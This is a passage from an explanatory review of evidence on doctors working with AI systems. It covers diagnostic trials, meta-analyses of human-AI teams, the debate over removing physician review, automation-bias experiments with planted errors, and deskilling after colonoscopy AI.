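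Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. Because it performed poorly on these cases, the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors would make a strong system's answers worse. The doctors' confidence averaged 57% after they used the software, far above their accuracy. The researchers found substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance.

An earlier rheumatology trial by some of the same researchers, this one with medical students, had a different result. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone. They also took longer, 505 seconds per case compared with 287. The students may have used the model to think further about the case, while the physicians used theirs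 to finish sooner. The trials differed in too many other ways to confirm this, but they suggest that using such a tool to save time can compete with using it to improve accuracy.

Physicians have also done better with AI on questions about treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases with open-ended questions about what to do next. Those who had GPT-4 scored at least 6 percentage points higher than those with ordinary references. Sánchez's review concluded that AI helps clinicians with detection but not with open-ended diagnosis. Its claim about diagnosis rested only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and the later trial on the same cases weakens it.

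### What a hundred experiments found

The results of a single trial depend heavily on its cases and software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

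They expressed the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). This makes experiments that use different scales comparable. A $g$ of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone ($g = -0.23$). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, the combination still did better than people alone ($g = 0.74$) but well below the AI alone ($g = -0.54$).

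One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so on balance their changes made the answers 4 points less accurate than the AI's own. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Since the AI was wrong on 27% of the birds, people must have corrected at least 17/27 of its errors, or 63%, and more if they also changed some of its right answers to wrong ones.

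Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, the clinicians who could gain the most from a system are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. A generalist who consults a system about a rare disease is in roughly the same position as the volunteers reading hotel reviews.

Most of the experiments in this analysis predate the spread of language models. The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read studies. By late October it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again outperformed people alone ($g = 0.53$), but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and the agents may have misread some studies. Results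 were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the difference.

Most of these experiments were not about medicine. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies from clinical settings. It found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician working with AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the review, clinicians did better when they considered the case and the AI's output together rather than in sequence. These findings are weaker evidence against human review than the 106 experiments are. A clinician's review that doesn't improve the AI's decisions wastes the clinician's time, but if it makes them worse, patients would have been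 better off without it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader survey of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from clinicians and AI working together. This is consistent with the other results if the studies usually compared the team with a clinician working alone. That comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, but to decide whether a doctor should have to approve every output, the hospital also needs to know how well the AI performs alone.

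There is good reason to doubt that these averages show the best people can do. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had left out features that would let participants learn when to rely on the AI. Someone who uses an unfamiliar system for an hour has little chance to discover where it fails. A radiologist who uses one for years has a better chance, but only if someone tells them how the cases turned out when they and the system disagreed. That feedback can take years to arrive, as the breast-screening arbiters found.

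Combining several opinions can also make AI more useful. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several humans and several AI systems diagnosed written cases most accurately. The humans and the AI systems tended to make different mistakes, so each could make up for the other's. Pooling their answers means no single doctor has to know when to overrule the AI, but it would cost more than having one doctor approve the AI's decision.

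### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and the investors and entrepreneurs Neal and Vinod Khosla. Drawing on this evidence, they argued that language models already match or surpass doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They predicted that by 2030 autonomous AI would be ready for "some, maybe many" of the workflows built on such tasks.

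Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) uses the 106 experiments to argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor makes the results worse. The essay predicts that the gap will widen as the systems improve and as doctors lose skills by relying on them. It also cites chess, where a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone for some years after computers began beating champions. By 2017, the computers were better without help.

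Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who try to correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The arithmetic supports this for nearly any realistic doctor. Such a system makes one mistake in 1,000 patients. A doctor who always caught that mistake would still do net harm by changing more than one of the other 999 answers to a wrong one. A doctor who caught 40% of the mistakes would do net harm by changing more than about one right answer in 2,500.

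But no system described so far has come close to 99.9% on a broad range of diagnoses. In the studies of MIRA and of Microsoft's system, scores mostly ran between 80% and 90%. In that range, the formula shows that review can make decisions better or worse. If a system is right 85% of the time, a clinician who corrects 40% of its errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones improves the results. If the clinician changes 10% of the right answers instead, the results get worse. The essay's claim therefore depends on how particular doctors behave with particular systems, and accuracy scores for the system alone can't show whether it is true.

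The chess comparison also has a weakness. Both players can see the whole board, and the computer receives the position without error. A medical system may receive a mistaken history or none at all, and a doctor who asks one more question can change the problem the system is solving. The doctor then has better information, an advantage that could persist even after the system reasons better than the doctor. That advantage would shrink if systems became good at obtaining the information themselves.

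The essay acknowledges several of these limits. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, and in a few recent studies doctors alone did as well as AI or better. Its strongest example with real patients is a 2023 trial in type 2 diabetes. People who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting one drug in response to repeated blood-sugar readings is a much narrower task than diagnosing a new patient, though the essay expects this kind of work to be automated first.

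Some of the authors stand to profit if regulators accept their view. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company run by his son Neal. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. In a later essay, Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author disclosed the investment in his son's company and called for experiments that put AI in control. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied to critics of these interests that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, which is a reason to read those essays sceptically as well. Khosla's and Emanuel's interests are a reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't affect the arithmetic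 or the 106 experiments, which other researchers assembled.

### Why doctors override correct answers

The essay attributes harmful overrides partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites evidence that roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

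A small calculation shows why general distrust is costly. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time. The doctor sets aside the system's answer for a random fifth of patients and uses personal judgment instead. Accuracy becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.87$$

A doctor who overrides a more accurate system without knowing which of its answers are wrong will correct some errors and may remember them as proof that the system needs watching. But patients do worse overall, because the doctor introduces more errors than they correct. Overrides help patients only if the doctor is right more often than the system in the cases they override. A doctor who is less accurate overall can achieve this only by choosing those cases well.

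Aversion to machines can't be the whole explanation. A doctor with no such aversion may override a correct answer out of confidence in a mistaken diagnosis, and the result looks the same in a trial. In the Prof. Valmed trial, the physicians instead relied on the software too much. But excessive trust alone can't make a doctor less accurate than the system, since a doctor who accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the system. People who see an AI's answers and still end up less accurate than it is must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

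Clinicians can override good advice on some patients and accept bad advice on others. If a hospital counters aversion by urging doctors to trust the system, they may override fewer correct answers but also catch fewer errors. Overall accuracy scores can't separate these effects. To do that, researchers have to know which of the system's answers were wrong, and some have planted errors themselves for this purpose.

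### How doctors replied

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies the essay cited were simulations and some contradicted its conclusions, IT之家 reports. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he also denied that carrying out a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. That week the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework under which physicians remain responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals.

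Whyte's first objection is about evidence, and better trials could answer it. His second would hold even if AI diagnosed perfectly, because a diagnosis doesn't determine what a particular patient should do about it. But this second objection doesn't show that a doctor should approve each diagnosis, because a patient could receive a diagnosis from a machine and then discuss it with a physician who had no power to change it.

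Sumant Ranji, a physician, doubts that the studies measured the right thing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he points out that medicine has tried for decades to improve care by measuring steps in the process, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, and has repeatedly found that improving these measures doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model helped clinicians document better diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

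The Kenyan result is a good reason not to infer better health from better scores. It is weaker support for human review, because clinicians stayed in charge throughout. Emanuel's side could argue that the clinicians may have failed to use good advice, and Ranji's side could argue that good advice may make little difference to the illnesses people bring to such clinics. The trial had no AI-only group, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

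The physician Robert Wachter accepted more of the argument, agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given well-chosen facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received the written case directly. He also compared doctors to hotel doormen, whose contributions beyond opening the door become obvious only after an automatic door has replaced them.

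Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They wrote that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness from a script, and that one of them reduced "the worst headache of their life" to a bad headache, a mistake a real patient would be less likely to make. They also argued that doctors who override a better system would cause deaths, unlike doormen, who are harmless, so whatever else doctors contribute has to outweigh those deaths.

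They also offered evidence from real patients. In a study of 461 visits, an AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient, and the physicians' own recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is closer to the situation in dispute than any written case, because the AI gathered the facts and the physician had the last word. But if many of the physicians never opened the AI's recommendation, the study compared doctors with AI and showed little about what happens when doctors review the AI's advice.

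By October the argument had reached American politics. Landi's *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (2026) reports that physicians objected when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The same month, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who had both worked on the GPT-4 trial with Goh, argued that clinicians must keep responsibility for treatment however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. They concede that AI may diagnose better than doctors do, but leave open how a doctor can take responsibility for a decision when the evidence suggests that changing it would, on average,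 make it worse.

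## Do clinicians notice when the system is wrong?

A doctor who takes responsibility for a system's decisions needs to catch at least some of its mistakes. Researchers have measured how often doctors do this, either by planting errors in a system's advice or by choosing cases where a real system had failed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. A radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow, and an omission error by missing a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

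### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. Each one assigned the mammogram a category on the standard scale for how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

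| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists rated mammograms incorrectly more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice, so the experiment can't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. If the most experienced group would have rated 65% correctly on their own, then wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 points, and right advice accounted for the rest of the 37-point gap between their accuracy with right and wrong advice.

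In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians' treatment decisions with and without AI advice. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each cause has its own standard drug. The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI system that scored the likelihood of each cause. On a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without the AI and 50% with it, which is no better than chance because each decision was whether or not to give a drug.

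Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system that made its own errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the AI's estimate. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted judgments (roughly 39 of 560), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate.

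This percentage is hard to interpret. The 560 judgments include many in which the AI was right, so the rate among its wrong estimates must be higher. But experts who judge the same image twice by eye also sometimes change their answer without any advice. Overall, the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it. A time limit on half of the images did not make these switches more common, but under time pressure the experts relied more on the AI and their resulting errors were larger.

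A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could check for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* because their assistant produced suggestions even when the doctor couldn't see them. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. When the assistant was wrong and its suggestions were visible, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, it matched in 19 of 47 (40%). Doctors would therefore have made many of these mistakes anyway, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

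The assistant also helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, they had no reference materials in either case. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

Experience seems to give some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such studies,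 also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Clinicians in general agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and wrong advice sometimes made them less confident. They do notice some errors, though their doubts are often not strong enough for them to reject the advice.

### Missing what the system did not flag

A doctor who sees a wrong mark on an image can look again at that spot. When the software misses something, it leaves no mark to check, so the doctor has to search the whole image.

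In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial system made by Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 healthy women in whom it had marked something. The median reader found 71% of the cancers that the system had missed when working without it, but only 39% when using it.

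With the AI, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second when they looked at these cancers (0.44 compared with 0.47). That fits a less thorough search, but the change seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

For healthy women, by contrast, readers were more accurate with the AI on cases where it was wrong. They correctly cleared 39% of the women it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they read without it. One possible reason is that readers took low scores as reassurance, since the system scored each mark out of 100 and displayed every mark that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. The researchers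 counted these marks as false alarms, yet only two of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall with the AI, compared with six when they read alone.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports the same combination when Swedish radiologists used a commercial system on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed.

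Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that radiologists missed more lung cancers when a supposed AI had called the X-rays normal, even though it was wrong on only 12 of 90 chest X-rays. The researchers had invented the AI results, and four of the 12 errors were missed cancers. Radiologists failed to order a follow-up scan for an estimated 2.7% of these cancers when they had no AI result, and for between 20.7% and 33.0% when they had one. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five radiologists and four X-rays. But the paper also cites an older mammography study with a similar result. When an earlier kind of detection software had missed a cancer, 21% of readers using the software found it, compared with 46% of readers without the software.

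These results are compatible with studies in which AI improved detection, because AI can help radiologists find the cancers it marks while making them more likely to miss the rest. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI. RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, reported an eye-tracking study in which AI also improved detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas.

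Suppose readers find 74 of every 100 cancers alone, and an AI marks 90 of the 100. If readers with AI find 85% of the marked cancers and 39% of the unmarked ones, the total is

$$0.85 \times 90 + 0.39 \times 10 \approx 80$$

With the AI, readers find about six more cancers overall. But they find about four of the ten that the AI misses, compared with about seven when reading alone. Screening has improved on average, but women whose cancers the AI misses get less protection from the human reader than before.

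### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors who understand AI's weaknesses resist its mistakes. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

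Graders scored each physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% when the AI's recommendations had no planted errors and 73.3% when those for three of the six cases did. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it averaged about 62% on the other three. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group used it.

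Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have scored higher or lower than 62% alone.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, the trial shows the harm of bad advice in general rather than a particular tendency to trust machines. The trial can't settle this, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

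In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Physicians diagnosed much less accurately when the advice was wrong, and the supposed source made no significant difference.

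Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but their accuracy did not change. Asking doctors whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will follow it. Physicians also varied widely in how well they diagnosed the two X-rays that came with wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists got both wrong, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

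Gaube's experiment supports the view that doctors don't need a special faith in computers to be misled by one. But AI advice can still be more dangerous than a colleague's because of when and how often doctors receive it. As Gaube and colleagues note, physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and they can question the answer. Software may present its answer before they have looked, and do so for every patient. A widely sold system can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. Gaube's experiment didn't test conversations with modern language models, whose fluent explanations may be more persuasive. Sánchez considers that plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

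### Making clinicians decide first

If early advice shapes what doctors look for, delaying it might help. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for procedures that interrupt automatic acceptance, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. According to a summary of this research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking.

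In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did no better than those who saw it first. But the researchers had not planted errors in the AI's answers, so the trial was not designed to test whether answering first helps physicians reject wrong ones.

A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis will notice when the AI disagrees, but someone still has to work out which of them is right, and that can be as hard as making the diagnosis. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians at a Japanese university judged whether an AI's output was correct before giving their own diagnosis. Their judgments of the AI were right 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of ten physicians who skipped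 this step.

The case for deciding first is stronger for omission errors, because a radiologist who searches the whole image before any marks appear can't treat their absence as a reason to stop looking. The British readers found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they worked this way, although some might have changed their minds after seeing that the software had marked nothing. A hospital that required this would lose some of the time it hoped to save.

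### Telling clinicians when to doubt the answer

Software can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on about half of their clinicians, who saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of all of its wrong predictions and a few of its right ones. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians withheld necessary treatment more often than they had without AI. Before starting, the clinicians had acknowledged that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and hospitals don't have those diagnoses in advance.

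In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested warnings instead. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and the option to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

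Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be very small or quite large. Because the physicians received both cues, the trial can't show which one helped, though only the traffic light could indicate which cases needed more attention.

Planted errors may also make the traffic light look more effective than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no reason to expect the other three models to make the same mistakes. When a language model makes its own error, other models trained on similar text may make it too. The light could then be green for a wrong answer, and both the recommendation and the light would mislead the doctor.

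How software presents its results may also matter. When the supposed AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, Bernstein's radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers on X-rays it had called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left more attention for the unmarked images. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

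The radiologists also agreed with false alarms more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0% compared with 80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues think the radiologists saw agreement as legally safer when the record would show any disagreement. A hospital that stores every AI result to investigate errors might therefore make its doctors slightly less willing to correct the AI.

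### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

The supposed AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main test and on half of the cases in the first Pakistani trial. Researchers use such high rates because a few dozen participants would otherwise see too few errors for the effect to be measured. These experiments can show that clinicians can follow bad advice, and those that also test clinicians without the AI can show that the advice makes them get cases wrong that they would have got right on their own. They can't show how many patients automation bias harms in ordinary practice.

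It is also unclear whether the results overstate or understate the problem. Participants may be less careful than usual because no patient is at risk, which would exaggerate it. But they may also become suspicious of the system after seeing repeated obvious errors, a warning that clinicians don't get when their software is nearly always right.

A clinician's doubts also become less informative as errors become rarer. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that make a clinician doubtful, and $f$ the share of right outputs that do. When the clinician feels a doubt, the probability that the system is wrong is

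$$\frac{ed}{ed + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose a clinician doubts 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, as in Dratsch's test, 1,000 outputs produce 180 justified doubts and 70 mistaken ones, so a doubt is right 72% of the time. If only 2% are wrong, the same number produces 12 justified doubts and 98 mistaken ones, so a doubt is right 11% of the time. The clinician is equally perceptive in both cases, but in the second has good reason to dismiss most doubts, including the 12 justified ones. Overriding a very accurate system is risky for the same reason.

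Errors are even rarer in screening. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, about eight cancers were diagnosed per 1,000 women. If an AI missed one in ten of them, a reader would encounter a missed cancer less than once in 1,000 mammograms. Taib's readers encountered one in nearly every four. A reader in ordinary practice may go weeks without encountering a cancer the AI missed, and may not learn of the miss until the woman develops symptoms.

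A more accurate system can still do less harm in total, even if nobody catches its errors. In the example above, a clinician who acted on every doubt about the worse system would leave 120 of its 300 errors uncorrected. A clinician who ignored every doubt about the better system would leave all 20 of its errors uncorrected, and the review would not protect those 20 patients.

Errors can also become more common without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the British study, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that mammogram readers who are used to a good system may overlook a decline after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that she recommended each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. If the hospital already knows the correct diagnoses for those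 images, it can measure a change in the error rate without relying on radiologists to notice it.

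## What skill and understanding are lost when clinicians rely on the system?

A doctor who works with an AI system every day may become worse at working without it, and so less able to catch its mistakes or take over when it fails. This loss of an ability the clinician once had is called deskilling. A hospital can test its software on images with known diagnoses, but it also has to monitor its doctors' skills. Clinicians may also lose understanding if they get used to receiving answers without reasons. Researchers have begun to measure deskilling, but most work on the loss of understanding is still philosophical.

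### A fall in detection in Poland

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors had its help only on some days.

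The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the software with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, with the software off |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
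| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate in the first row fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. Patients whose doctors have a high detection rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a lasting fall of this size would probably harm patients.

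The result also casts some doubt on trials that credited AI with finding more adenomas. The Polish doctors' detection rate was 28.4% before they had any software. In the months after installation, it was 25.3% with the software on and 22.4% with it off, so comparing only the later figures would suggest a benefit even though both are below the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing doctors using it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

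### What else changed that winter

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 (including those done with AI) after doctors began using the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier schedule may have left doctors tired or rushed.

This is less convincing because the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies the study counted. The increase came after Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so at least some of the extra procedures probably replaced screening ones that it would not have counted.

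The suspension raises a different problem, because patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients.

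Zhou also points out that the study had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Even a skilled doctor finds less when they rush this step.

The detection rate with the software on isn't enough to tell whether the doctors had become less skilled or less attentive, or whether the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas would lower detection both with and without AI, but so could a decline in the doctors' performance if the software made up for only part of it.

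*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with two other rows in the table, which show no significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. The first result is weak evidence against deskilling. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The steady rate of advanced adenomas is more reassuring, because these are the growths most likely to become cancer. However, they were so rare that the confidence interval allows for a change of nearly half in either direction.

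Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they had AI. Either change could lead a doctor working without AI to miss a growth, but a doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen could presumably start again within days, while a lost ability would take longer to rebuild.

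### Looking for the same effect elsewhere

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is a Norwegian trial that shares an author with it, Yuichi Mori. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

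The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The confidence interval for the change in odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

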